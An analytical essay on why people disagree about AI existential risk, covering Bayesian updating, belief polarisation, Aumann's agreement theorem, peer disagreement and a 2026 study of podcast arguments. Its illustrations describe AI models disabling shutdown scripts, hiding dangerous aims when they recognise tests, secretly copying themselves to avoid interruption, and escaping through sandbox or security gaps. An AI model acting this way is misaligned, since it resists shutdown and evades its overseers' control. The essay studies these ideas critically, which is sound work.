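Suppose that during a test, an AI model receives information that an engineer is about to switch it off, and it disables the shutdown script. Two people who hear about this both think the result is five times as probable if AI is going to cause an existential catastrophe this century than if it isn't, which is a likelihood ratio of 5. The first person is concerned about AI risk and starts with a 25% probability of catastrophe. Their odds go from 1 to 3 to 5 to 3, which is 62.5%. The second is a sceptic who starts at 0.1%. Their odds go from 1 to 999 to 5 to 999, which is about 0.5%.

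Both people multiplied their odds by five, although an onlooker might think the sceptic had ignored the result. The concerned person's odds are still 333 times the sceptic's, as they were before the test. The ratio between two people's odds stays the same as long as they agree about the strength of every piece of evidence.

They may well disagree about its strength, though. The sceptic might point out that the engineers trained the model to finish tasks and then gave it one that it could not finish if it was switched off. If almost any model would disable the script under those conditions, the result is about as probable in a safe world as in a dangerous one. The sceptic might then use a ratio of 1.1, which would raise a probability of 0.1% to 0.11%. The ratio depends on a background assumption about whether the test produced the behaviour or uncovered it, and two people can disagree about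 that while both applying Bayes' rule correctly.

### What it would take to change a sceptic's mind

In the 2023 study, the sceptical group's median was 0.12% after eight weeks of argument and the concerned group's was 20%. Moving a person from 0.12% to 20% means raising their odds from about 1:832 to 1:4, which takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 208. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, so eight pieces would be enough if each had a ratio of 2, but it would take about 56 if each had a ratio of 1.1.

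A ratio of 208 is large but not absurd. A positive result from a medical test that detects 99% of cases and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people has a ratio of 99. A concerned person who puts the risk at 20% would also need equally strong evidence of safety to come down to 0.12%.

Eight results that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 give a combined ratio of 256 only if they are independent. Suppose all eight come from shutdown tests with the same design. If the design is sound, models disable the shutdown script 80% of the time in a world heading for catastrophe and 40% of the time in a safe one. If the design is flawed, the test itself provokes the behaviour, and models disable the script 80% of the time in both worlds. A sceptic who thinks the design is as likely to be flawed as sound gets a ratio of 1.33 from the first result. All eight together give a ratio of only 1.99, which raises a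 0.12% probability of catastrophe to 0.24%. Eight such results in a row would be very unlikely if the design were sound and the world safe, but much more likely if the design were flawed, so the sceptic mostly concludes that it is flawed.

Repeating the test will not help much, because with these numbers the combined ratio can never exceed 1 divided by the probability that the design is flawed. For the ratio to reach 208, the sceptic would already have to be more than 99.5% sure that the design is sound. People concerned about AI risk sometimes answer doubts with a longer list of worrying results. If a sceptic has the same objection to every item, it would be better to argue about the objection or find evidence that avoids it. The sceptic also needs a good reason for the objection, because almost any series of results looks weak to someone who assumes they all share a flaw.

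### When the same evidence moves people apart

In these examples the evidence moved both people in the same direction, though by different amounts, but it can also move people in opposite directions. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) describes two people, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is winning, but Alice thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

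Jern and colleagues worked out when the same evidence can move people's beliefs in opposite directions. They consider people who agree on how the factors in a situation are connected but disagree on how probable each one is. For these people, this can happen only if something other than the disputed claim also affects the evidence directly, as the choice of colours does in the chess game.

In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed, which the psychologists attributed to bias. Jern and colleagues show that unbiased people could have reacted the same way. Suppose a supporter is 80% sure that the death penalty deters crime, thinks most experts probably disagree, and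 suspects that researchers tend to find what experts expect. With the probabilities in their example, the supporter becomes 88% sure after reading both studies, while an opponent with the reverse opinions goes from 20% to 12%.

They claim only that the experiment cannot rule out that participants reasoned like this. When they filled in the probabilities at random for the structures that allow people to move apart, people did so in only roughly 5 to 12% of trials.

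In a 1991 study by Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same description of a breakdown that had been safely contained. Both groups became more certain of their original views on its safety. Supporters may have expected breakdowns and taken the containment as a sign of a safe plant, while opponents may have thought that a safe plant would not break down. People could easily read a near miss with an AI system in the same two ways.

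Good behaviour by an AI model can also divide people. In another invented example, a model gets through a hundred safety tests without a single mistake. Maria and Tom both start with a 20% probability that it has dangerous aims, and they agree on these figures:

| Kind of model | Chance of a spotless record |
|---|---|
| Safe aims (makes innocent mistakes) | 50% |
| Dangerous aims, cannot recognise a test | 10% |
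| Dangerous aims, recognises tests and hides its aims | 100% |

They differ only on whether a dangerous model could recognise the tests. Maria thinks the chance is 10%, and Tom thinks it is 90%. Maria therefore expects a dangerous model to have a spotless record 19% of the time and a safe one 50% of the time. The ratio of these is 0.38, so her probability of dangerous aims falls to 9%. Tom also expects 50% for a safe model but 91% for a dangerous one. His ratio is 1.82, so his probability rises to 31%.

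To be alarmed by a spotless record, Tom must suspect deception and also have a reason to think that safe models make more mistakes than unsafe ones. Suspecting deception only makes good behaviour very weak evidence of safety. If safe models always had spotless records, his ratio would be 0.91 and the tests would still reassure him slightly. But if he accepts that safe models make more mistakes, a mistake should reassure him, and his probability should have dropped to 4% if the model had made one.

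If Tom would have become more worried whatever the model did, he would be breaking Bayes' rule. The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks this is a general problem for attempts to explain polarisation as rational. *Rational Polarization* points out that the standard Bayesian assumptions require a person's present opinion to match their estimate of their own future rational opinion, so they cannot predict which way it will move. Yet *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* notes that people often can, because they sort themselves into like-minded groups. An engineer may be able to predict becoming more worried after joining an AI safety organisation, or less worried after joining a company where nobody takes the subject seriously. Dorst thinks such shifts can still be rational, but he has to give up some of the standard assumptions to defend them.

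### Failed predictions

Predictions leave room for disagreement too, because a theory predicts very little without auxiliary assumptions, which are further beliefs about matters such as the instruments and the circumstances. If a prediction fails, the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, but logic alone does not show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine thesis, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. Jern and colleagues cite both philosophers for the point that people rarely judge a hypothesis in isolation.

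Astronomers faced this choice twice in the nineteenth century. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, they blamed the assumption that they knew of all the planets, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury strayed from its predicted path, some of them proposed another unseen planet, but it did not exist, and the error was in Newton's theory.

Consider the theory that AI models above a certain level of ability will resist shutdown, and the assumption that this year's models have reached that level. If both are true, this year's models will resist shutdown in tests. Suppose that none of them do and, for simplicity, that this result had a 50% chance if at least one of the two beliefs was false. A person who was 95% sure of the theory and 60% sure of the assumption should now be 88% sure of the theory and only 7% sure of the assumption. After the same result, someone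 who was 50% sure of the theory and 95% sure of the assumption should be only about 5% sure of the theory.

Likewise, a sceptic who predicted that no language model would manage a certain task can decide, once a model does, that the task never required much intelligence. Neither response is necessarily an excuse, but the first person now has to give up any other argument that assumes this year's models are very capable, and the sceptic can no longer use similar tasks as evidence of what machines lack.

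### Can reasonable people agree to disagree?

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people with the same prior cannot assign different probabilities to an event if their current probabilities for it are common knowledge (*Agreeing to Disagree*, 1976). A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

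The two people may have different information. In Aumann's example, they start with no idea which way a coin is biased, and each tosses it once in private. One gets heads and puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, while the other gets tails and puts it at 1/3. When they share these estimates, each can infer what the other saw, and both move to 1/2.

The proof averages each person's probability over every situation compatible with what is common knowledge. The first person's probability is p in all of these situations, whatever that person has seen, so the average is p. By the same reasoning, the second person's average is q. Both averages cover the same situations and use the same prior, so p and q must be equal.

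Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, a card is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, and two people want the probability that it is A or D. The first knows only whether it is in the pair A and B or the pair C and D. The second knows only whether it is D. The card is A, so the first person answers 1/2 and the second 1/3, and each can work out the other's answer. They still differ because the second person cannot rule out C, and if the card were C, the first person would not know the second's answer.

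If they take turns announcing their answers, the disagreement disappears. When the second person announces 1/3, the first learns that the card is not D. If the card were C, the first person would now answer 0. Instead, the first person repeats 1/2, so the second rules out C and also answers 1/2.

People arguing about AI do not meet these conditions. They probably don't have the same prior, although this is hard to check, because a prior in Aumann's sense is what a person would believe before receiving any of the relevant information. Their probabilities are not common knowledge either, since "doom" means different things to different people. Aumann expected probabilities to become common knowledge when two people tell each other theirs and trust each other, but someone who thinks Hubinger's warning is marketing does not trust him. Each side may also think the other reasons badly. Aumann suggested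 that even people who respect each other may disagree because they suspect each other of systematic biases.

Even a shared prior might not guarantee agreement. In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four further assumptions in the proof. One is that both people have common knowledge of what their shared prior is, and another is that they have common knowledge that both update by Bayes' rule. He shows that if any of the four is weakened, people with a common prior can knowingly disagree. He is also reluctant to call it irrational when scientists still disagree after decades of exchanging views, or jurors after a long trial.

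The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson take a harsher view of disagreement in *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004). They argue that similar results hold even when people are slightly unsure whether they have understood each other, have biases they try to correct, or fall short of perfect Bayesian reasoning, but that the common prior assumption does matter. In their test, John and Mary are estimating the age of a car, and Mary should not be able to predict whether John's next estimate will be above or below the one she has just given. People routinely fail this test, and anyone who has followed the AI dispute can predict which side will give the lower estimate of risk next.

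Cowen and Hanson suspect that most disagreement comes from self-favouring priors, meaning that people believe, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. People criticise this bias in others, for example when a judge hears a case in which he has an interest. Cowen and Hanson therefore call typical disagreements dishonest, meaning that people break the standards they apply to everyone else, usually through self-deception rather than lying.

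The accusation is harder to prove in the AI dispute, because both sides have some evidence for trusting their own judgement. AI researchers know the systems, and superforecasters have their records. This evidence may not be good enough for this question, but relying on it is more than self-regard. A fair check would be whether a researcher who trusts technical knowledge also gives weight to LeCun's, and whether a sceptic who trusts forecasting records would still trust them if the superforecasters had said 20%.

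### How much should an opponent's opinion count?

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have about the same evidence and are about as likely to judge it correctly. In a standard example by the philosopher David Christensen, which *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?* (2009) also discusses, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic work out in their heads what each person in their group owes for a restaurant meal. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. Most people would say that both should become less confident.

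Conciliatory views extend this to other disagreements. Christensen (2018), in *Epistemology of disagreement*, argues that one should often be much less confident when other competent people disagree. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, argues for giving a peer's conclusion the same weight as one's own, because otherwise a person could conclude from a long series of disagreements alone that the peer had made most of the mistakes. According to steadfast views, a person who has judged the evidence correctly can sometimes keep their opinion, because a peer's mistake does not make the evidence weaker.

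Elga denies that giving peers' opinions equal weight would force people to suspend judgement about almost everything interesting, even though intelligent friends disagree about most of it. In the restaurant case, the friends agree about arithmetic and differ over one sum. In the AI dispute, someone who expects a fast takeoff and thinks alignment is very hard will disagree with a typical sceptic about a dozen related questions, and may decide that the sceptic is not a peer on this subject. The sceptic can reach the same conclusion about them. Sometimes one of them will be right, but each is discounting the other because of the very opinions in dispute.

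It is also unclear what equal weight means in numbers. The 2009 paper shows that several obvious ways of turning it into a Bayesian rule do not work. Averaging 0.12% and 20% gives about 10%, while taking the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%. Averaging also makes the answer depend on the order of the steps, which should not matter. If both people learn of a result with a likelihood ratio of 5 and then average their probabilities, they get 28%, but if they average first and then learn of the result, they get 36%.

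Averaging also changes low estimates proportionally more than high ones. If a sceptic at 0.12% gives a 5% weight to the concerned group's 20%, the result is 1.1%, about nine times the original figure, while a concerned person at 20% who gives the same weight to the sceptic's figure ends up at 19%. Anyone who takes the other side at all seriously will therefore find a very low probability hard to maintain. But a sceptic can reasonably reply that the same rule would give great influence to any alarming claim from someone they cannot quite dismiss.

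### Is this a deep disagreement?

A more pessimistic possibility is that the two sides share too little for argument to work at all. The philosopher Robert Fogelin thought some disputes are like this. In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), he points out that ordinary argument relies on many shared beliefs and shared ways of settling questions. Two baseball fans who disagree about how many triples a player hit can look it up. If one of them rejects record books in general, they have nothing more to discuss.

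Fogelin calls a disagreement deep when it comes from a clash between framework propositions, the underlying principles that people normally take for granted when they argue. In his example of racial quotas, opponents assume that only individuals can have moral claims against each other, while supporters assume that groups can have them too. The two sides might agree about all the history and statistics and still disagree about quotas. Neither agreeing on the facts nor answering ordinary criticisms, such as bias or vagueness, settles such a dispute. Fogelin concludes that no rational procedure can resolve it and that only persuasion is left. He adds that heated or stubborn disagreements need not be deep, and that deep ones may be uncommon.

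Fogelin's critics think he gave up too soon on resolving deep disagreements. Lugg (1986), in *Deep Disagreement and Informal Logic*, replies that people often reach common ground by arguing, and that a dispute nobody can resolve now may be resolvable later. Feldman, in *Deep Disagreement, Rational Resolutions, and Critical Thinking*, argues that the evidence must support a framework proposition, count against it or be neutral. If it is neutral, both people should suspend judgement, which ends their disagreement even though the question stays open. Henderson (2020), in *Resolution of Deep Disagreement*, notes that readers have understood Fogelin in two ways. Some think he locates the trouble in the nature of framework propositions, and Feldman answers that reading. Others think he locates it in the people's lack of common ground, and Feldman's reply is less obviously relevant to that reading.

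Most of the dispute between people concerned about AI risk and informed sceptics does not fit Fogelin's description. Whether training gives AI systems lasting goals and whether people could stop a system that went wrong are factual questions, even if the decisive evidence is not available yet. The reviewers of Carlsmith's report also accepted a common list of premises and expressed their doubts as probabilities, which is close to what Fogelin means by normal argument.

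Some parts of the dispute are about method or values, and new evidence may not settle them. People who think it meaningless to put a probability on an unprecedented catastrophe will not change their minds because of another test result, since they object to the method. When a sceptic cites the superforecasters' records, a concerned reader may reply that success on two-year questions shows little about the year 2100. They disagree about which track record is relevant. Carlsmith's last premise, that the disempowerment of humanity would be an existential catastrophe, is partly a moral judgement, so facts alone may not settle it.

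The people involved cannot easily tell which kind of dispute they are in, a difficulty that Adams (2005) raises in *Knowing when Disagreements are Deep*. An argument may have failed because the two sides hold different principles, or just because it was poor. Deciding too early that the other side has a different framework gives concerned people an excuse not to improve their argument and sceptics an excuse not to answer it.

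Feldman's solution is also awkward to apply here. Somebody who suspends judgement about AI catastrophe would, in Lohn's terms, assign most of their view to ignorance rather than choose 50% or any other number. Two people could both do that and still disagree about whether to pause AI development, because that decision also depends on how much risk they will accept when they don't know the odds.

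## How technical background shapes what people expect of advanced AI

People need background assumptions to judge evidence about AI, and they often pick these up in the field they trained in. A decision theorist, a machine-learning engineer and a security researcher may expect quite different things of the same AI system, even before the question of extinction comes up. Economists and historians bring their own assumptions, mostly about how fast technologies spread.

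Suppose a battery company gives an AI agent three months to find a cheaper electrolyte, the substance that carries charge inside a battery. The agent can read papers, run simulations on rented computers and order laboratory tests. In the eighth week, the agent reads an email announcing that the company will switch it off for two weeks because another project needs the computers. What will the agent do?

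### The goal-directed optimiser

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its actions will lead to. The standard rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to it.

Suppose the agent gives a value of 1 to finding the electrolyte and 0 to failing. If it accepts the interruption, it has a 50% chance of success. If it secretly copies itself to another server and carries on, it has a 70% chance, including the risk that someone catches it. The expected utilities are 0.5 and 0.7, so the agent copies itself.

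If the agent also cares about following instructions, and this lowers the value of disobeying by 0.3, then copying itself is worth only 0.4 and it accepts the interruption. This small change in the agent's values reverses the prediction, and decision theory does not determine which values a trained agent will have.

This way of thinking explains well how a harmless task could lead to harmful behaviour, and why greater ability might make things worse, since a less capable agent would never have found the server. To someone who thinks like this, instrumental convergence is close to common sense, and it would be strange for a very capable agent to let people stop it halfway through a task.

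Yudkowsky reasons about advanced AI much as the battery agent does, by comparing the expected results of different actions. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) breaks down the argument he gave on the Lex Fridman podcast. He said that a sufficiently intelligent AI would rather exploit a security hole than ask to be copied, because asking people is slow and might alert them.

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objects that this picture of AI comes from an idealised model of human decision makers, while real AI systems are often unlike minds. He starts instead from how people develop AI systems and describes general intelligence as a comprehensive set of AI services. The battery company might use one system to search the literature, another to propose compounds and another to schedule tests, and none would need an aim that lasted three months. Even a single agent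 may lack the fixed values assumed in the calculation above.

### The trained system

A machine-learning engineer would want to know how the company's supplier trained the agent. Training repeatedly adjusts the billions of numbers inside a neural network to make its outputs score better, so the engineer would ask how long the training tasks were, what the scoring rewarded, and whether anyone ever interrupted the agent. If the training included interruptions and rewarded a tidy handover, the agent will probably write up its notes and stop.

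An engineer may worry more about the early weeks of an AI agent's months-long project than about the later ones. If its training tasks took an hour each, the agent could lose track of earlier results, repeat simulations that had already failed, or announce a success because plausible reports used to score well. People who build these systems often see such failures, so they readily accept that training rewards whatever looks good to the people scoring it. They find it much stranger that the agent might have a lasting private aim, since nobody trained it to have one.

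The engineer's picture is unreliable for predicting behaviour in situations unlike any in the training data. If an agent has never read an email announcing that its owner is about to switch it off, its record on other tasks is a poor guide to how it will react.

Paul Christiano reasons like a machine-learning researcher and is still very concerned about AI risk. According to Filan (2021), he took a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems learn from data, and later ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) responds to Yudkowsky's published list of reasons to expect disaster with 19 points of agreement and 27 of disagreement. He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that rewarding an AI for something does not generally make the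 reward its goal. Once a system is capable enough, many different motives could lead it to score well, because scoring well is how it keeps its influence.

Most of the disagreements are about how people would get to that point. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities while it waits for a chance to act. Christiano answers that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, so training selects strongly against any system that holds back. He expects that before an AI can design molecular machines, people will have seen others do things only slightly less impressive. He also thinks natural selection is a weak analogy for training because developers can shape training on purpose, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If someone had bred people to be friendly and to accept correction, he expects they would be friendly across the whole range of current human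 behaviour, although the breeding might stop working far beyond that range.

Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky conflates two claims. He accepts that developers must get alignment right on the first critical try, but not that they can learn nothing about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He therefore largely agrees with the engineer who expects to learn by watching things fail. But he adds that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not force them to solve it in time. For example, the battery company will complain if the agent loses its notes, but has no reason to complain that the agent would resist shutdown if it were ten times more capable.

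A sceptic could agree with all 27 of Christiano's objections and would still have to address his first point of agreement. Showing that Yudkowsky is wrong about how AI develops therefore does not show that the risk is small. It does remove most of the reason for near-certainty, and Christiano repeatedly calls Yudkowsky overconfident. Christiano thinks society has put so little effort into alignment that nobody knows how hard it is.

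### The system under attack

A security researcher would first ask who might want the battery agent to misbehave, and what it could reach if it did. A competitor could hide instructions in a web page that the agent is likely to read. An employee could have left a password in a shared folder. The researcher would assume that something will eventually make the agent act against its owner, and would limit in advance what it can access.

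From this point of view, a clean record in ordinary use means little, because an attacker looks for the one situation that nobody tested. One of the podcast arguments in Koçak and colleagues is that many things have to go right for a complex system to work, but one thing going wrong can break it. Yudkowsky argues on the podcast that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet, that security systems have both human and technical holes, and that an AI that can find flaws in code will get out through one of them. This resembles a break-in, with an AI as the intruder. Someone who has spent years watching clever people defeat safeguards will find it natural that an AI might do the same.

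But listing security holes does not show how likely anyone is to exploit them. Security researchers assume there is an attacker, while the dispute about AI risk is largely about whether there will be one. Security work may also make permanent catastrophe seem strange, since companies usually survive a breach and fix the hole. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, said on the podcast that the comparison fails here because people can recover from cybersecurity mistakes but not from extinction.

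The security view also gives reason to doubt one of Christiano's hopes. He points out that in nearly every field it is much easier to check research than to produce it, so people could let AI systems work on alignment and check the results. That is a fair description of honest research, but it is much harder to find a flaw that a capable author has hidden on purpose.

According to *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026), LeCun blames leaky sandboxes for the incidents in 2026 in which AI agents did things their developers had not authorised. Sandboxes are sealed-off computing environments that are supposed to contain an agent. If a sandbox leaked, its owner has to repair it, but the leak does not explain why the agent went through the gap. This security explanation is much more reassuring to people who expect sandboxes to improve than to those who expect agents to get better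 at finding gaps.

Safety engineering is a different discipline from security, though outsiders easily confuse the two. A safety engineer usually estimates how often parts wear out or operators make mistakes, without assuming an intelligent opponent. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people increasingly treat AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. It rejects this view and argues for a broader concept that connects AI safety with work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Khlaaf's former career in safety engineering may help to explain why she insists on falsifiable claims, since safety engineers work with failure rates and there are none for a machine that does not exist yet.

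People from different fields can misunderstand each other when they use the word "conservative." In 2001, Yudkowsky gave the example of a toll bridge. A conservative forecast of revenue assumes that half as many people as expected will drive across it, while a conservative design assumes that ten times as many will, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. A forecaster who gives extinction a very low probability is being conservative in the first sense, and a researcher who prepares for a hostile superintelligence is being conservative in the second. Neither is wrong, but it is a mistake to treat the design assumption as a prediction or the forecast as a safety margin.

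### Engineering and philosophy

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, describes two common approaches to the risks of machine learning in *More Is Different for AI* (2022). People who take the engineering approach start from problems that existing systems have and consider which will get worse. Those who take the philosophy approach start from thought experiments about very advanced systems. He says the two approaches mostly lead to "wildly different predictions" about which risks matter. In his experience, people committed to engineering tend to regard philosophy as confused and ungrounded, while people committed to philosophy regard most engineering work as misguided or beside the point.

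Steinhardt thinks most machine-learning researchers underrate philosophy, and he tries to show this with an argument that engineers should accept. In physics, biology and economics, large systems often behave in qualitatively different ways from small ones. For example, a few cars move freely, but enough cars cause traffic jams, which nobody could discover by studying one car. Machine-learning systems have also changed qualitatively as they grew. An engineer who takes this evidence seriously should therefore expect more such changes, and not assume that future systems will fail only in the ways present ones do.

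People who try to predict these failures usually reason from existing AI or from human beings. Steinhardt recommends also using thought experiments, but warns that all three have weaknesses. Existing AI suggests that the battery agent will lose its notes. Human behaviour might suggest that it will get bored or ambitious, and the thought experiment about an optimiser suggests that it will copy itself. Someone who considers only one of these will miss failures that the others suggest.

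He disagrees with the philosophers mainly because he thinks experimental findings generalise surprisingly well, so researchers can learn a lot about later systems by testing today's. He concludes that neither approach is satisfying and that nobody has a single good way to think about risks from future systems. If he is right, extreme probabilities in either direction are hard to defend. His argument from scale also gives less support to people worried about AI risk than it may seem to. It is a reason to expect surprises, but these could make AI systems easier to control as well as harder.

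### What podcast guests disagree about

Steinhardt was describing his own experience. Koçak and colleagues, who work at business schools, looked for a pattern in many recorded arguments. They used episodes 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman podcast, which ran from April 2018 to March 2026, except for two they could not obtain. Language models summarised what each guest had said about the effects of AI, then split the summaries into conclusions and the premises supporting them. Models from DeepSeek and Anthropic each did both steps independently, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 compared their work and made the final decision.

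The models sorted the premises into five types:

- A factual premise is about the present or the past, such as Yudkowsky's remark that developers train AI on computers connected to the internet.
- A forecast is about the future, such as LeCun's expectation that superintelligence will arrive gradually.
- A causal premise says what leads to what. One example is LeCun's claim that gradual progress lets developers add safeguards as they go.
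- An evaluative premise says what is good or reasonable. The investor Marc Andreessen used one when he said that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof.
- A definitional premise says what something is or what a word covers.

Of the 1,943 conclusions about AI, 209 concerned existential risk. The models classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. They compared each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different person, and classed 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs (82%) as incompatible. They then searched each incompatible pair for premises that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a root disagreement if it would remain even after the others were settled.

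The table shows that the types' shares of the root disagreements do not match their shares of the premises, as they would if disagreements fell on premises at random. The last two columns cover two other debates that the study analysed in the same way. All figures are percentages.

| Type of premise | Existential risk: share of premises | Existential risk: share of root disagreements | Jobs: share of root disagreements | AI companions: share of root disagreements |
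|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 28.6 | 40.1 | 37.8 | 42.3 |
| Forecast | 10.7 | 25.7 | 47.8 | 10.7 |
| Factual | 38.6 | 19.0 | 7.5 | 6.9 |
| Evaluative | 16.6 | 11.1 | 6.7 | 29.6 |
| Definitional | 5.5 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 10.4 |

Causal claims and forecasts account for two thirds of the root disagreements about existential risk but only 39% of the premises. Causal claims are overrepresented by 11.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 16.9) and forecasts by 15.0 points (11.1 to 19.0). Values account for a smaller share of the root disagreements than of the premises. The method can detect conflicts over values, since it found many in the debate about AI companions.

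The figure for facts is low partly because speakers mention many facts that nobody disputes, such as Yampolskiy's observation that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. These increase the share of factual premises without adding disagreements. Current facts still account for almost a fifth of the root disagreements.

Across the whole podcast, speakers left 32.3% of their causal premises unstated, compared with 9.1% of factual premises and 4.9% of forecasts. The unstated causal premises are often ones that people in one field take for granted and people in another have never considered. A decision theorist may not explain why having a goal gives an agent a reason to avoid shutdown. An engineer may not mention that developers will test each version before they build the next. Listeners then supply the missing premise from their own field, and may reject an argument the speaker never made.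 The 32.3% figure is an estimate, because the models inferred the missing premises on the assumption that each speaker was trying to be coherent.

Koçak and colleagues asked two doctoral students to check the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 out of 200 without reservation. This is encouraging, but the students worked from summaries that the models had written, and they did not check the later comparisons between speakers. In those comparisons, the DeepSeek and Anthropic models found the same conflict about existential risk in 74% of cases and agreed on exactly which premises it involved in 60%. When they matched, they agreed on its type 85% of the time. Errors of this size probably would not erase the large gaps in the table, but they might erase differences of a point or two.

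All the speakers were guests on one podcast, whose host likes to discuss science and technology, so they are not a representative sample of AI experts or of sceptics. They were speaking in public, and the study makes no claim about their private reasons. Some of the optimists would not count as sceptics here, because six of the optimistic arguments are that advanced AI will protect humanity from other threats, which assumes AI will be very powerful.

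The five types do not include a separate category for disagreements about what counts as evidence, a limitation Koçak and colleagues acknowledge. Andreessen dismissed existential risk on the podcast because the arguments for it contain no testable hypotheses, whereas Yudkowsky described a specific sequence of events. The models classed this root disagreement as factual, but it is about method. Sceptics who reject the whole framing, as Khlaaf and Vermeer do, are therefore easy to misclassify.

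### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The study's most detailed example compares LeCun's appearance on the podcast with Yampolskiy's. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expects developers to start with systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as the systems become smarter. He also expects many companies to have advanced AI, so people can use good systems against rogue ones. He argues that the wish to dominate is natural to social animals, and that developers have no significant incentive to put it into machines. He compares AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement without first finding a general principle of safety.

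Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and compares the attempt to building a perpetual motion machine. People would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Formal verification, or mathematically proving that a program does what it should, never gives complete certainty. An AI that rewrites itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee would cover them.

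The models found seven disagreements and identified three as roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up?
- Could good AI systems contain rogue ones before the damage became irreversible?
- Does the long history of countermeasures to new technologies apply to disasters that allow no second chance?

They traced the other four disagreements to the question about gradual improvement. Those four are about whether guardrails added step by step can ensure safety, whether anyone can guarantee that an AI will obey, whether better AI is safer, and whether the turbojet or the perpetual motion machine is the better comparison.

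This map is useful, but parts of it look doubtful. If Yampolskiy came to agree that AI will improve gradually, he could still argue that no proof covers a system that rewrites itself, because that argument doesn't depend on speed. At least some of the four disagreements would therefore remain. The roots about rogue systems and countermeasures both rest on his premise that existential risks allow no second chance. LeCun does not have to deny this premise, since extinction is irreversible by definition. He doubts that a failure would get that far before people dealt with it.

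The two conclusions are also less opposed than they sound. Nobody can guarantee that a jet engine will never fail, yet people fly every day. Yampolskiy could answer that even a small risk adds up if it never goes away. A 1% chance of catastrophe each year becomes a 63% chance over a century, and it keeps rising towards certainty. But suppose the yearly risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, as it might if AI safety improves the way LeCun thinks jet engines did. The total then levels off at about 14%. These numbers are only illustrations, and 14% would still alarm most people, but they show that the disagreement is really about whether each year's experience makes the next year safer.

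### Design or emergence

Koçak and colleagues also collected the causal stories each side tells about existential risk. The most common pessimistic story, which appears in 14 arguments by 12 speakers, is that a misaligned superintelligence will pursue goals that have no place for people. The most common optimistic one, in 10 arguments by 10 speakers, is that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. Another six optimistic arguments hold that AI will lack the drives that evolution gave to animals. The researchers summarise the division as one between design and emergence. Optimists see AI as a product whose behaviour its makers can anticipate and control, while pessimists see it as the result of a process whose abilities and failures exceed what people can foresee.

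This contrast is partly the researchers' own interpretation, because they matched the stories from the two sides by hand. It also leaves out some sceptics. In eight optimistic arguments, the real danger is people misusing AI, which a person could believe on either view of how AI comes about. Still, the contrast resembles a division Severin Field found in a survey of AI experts, between those who see AI as a tool and those who see it as an agent.

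LeCun is the best-known defender of the design view. He wants developers to build "objective-driven AI" with explicit guardrails, such as an instruction to obey people. On the podcast he said that large language models can't be controlled this way, so his strongest reassurance applies to a different kind of AI from the chatbots and agents most companies now sell. Even objective-driven AI would face Russell's King Midas problem, because "obey people" is hard to define precisely.

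The events of 2026 have not changed Yann LeCun's mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) is based on an interview with him for Fortune at the start of October. On 12 October he told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover is science fiction and that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity, according to the Korean news site iNews24. He argued that an all-powerful AI cannot suddenly appear because progress comes gradually and in many separate fields. He also said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers.

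LeCun told the same audience that current AI mostly reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development. People worried about AI risk are likely to focus on that exception, because writing software is a large part of AI research and they fear a fast takeoff driven by AI that can improve AI. LeCun sees these as two narrow skills in a system that still does not understand the physical world. He heads AMI Labs and argues that progress in robotics needs a new kind of AI that can predict what to do next, as people do. That gives him a commercial reason to stress the limits of language models, although he held this view before the company existed.

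Other sceptics argue from the nature of intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has argued that human intelligence does not separate neatly into reasoning power and goals, because common sense, emotions and values all shape how people think. If that is true of intelligence in general, a machine that can outwit humanity is unlikely to pursue a single goal with no sense of proportion. Four speakers in the podcast study made related arguments, including that a system intelligent enough to destroy the world would also be able to reason about ethics.

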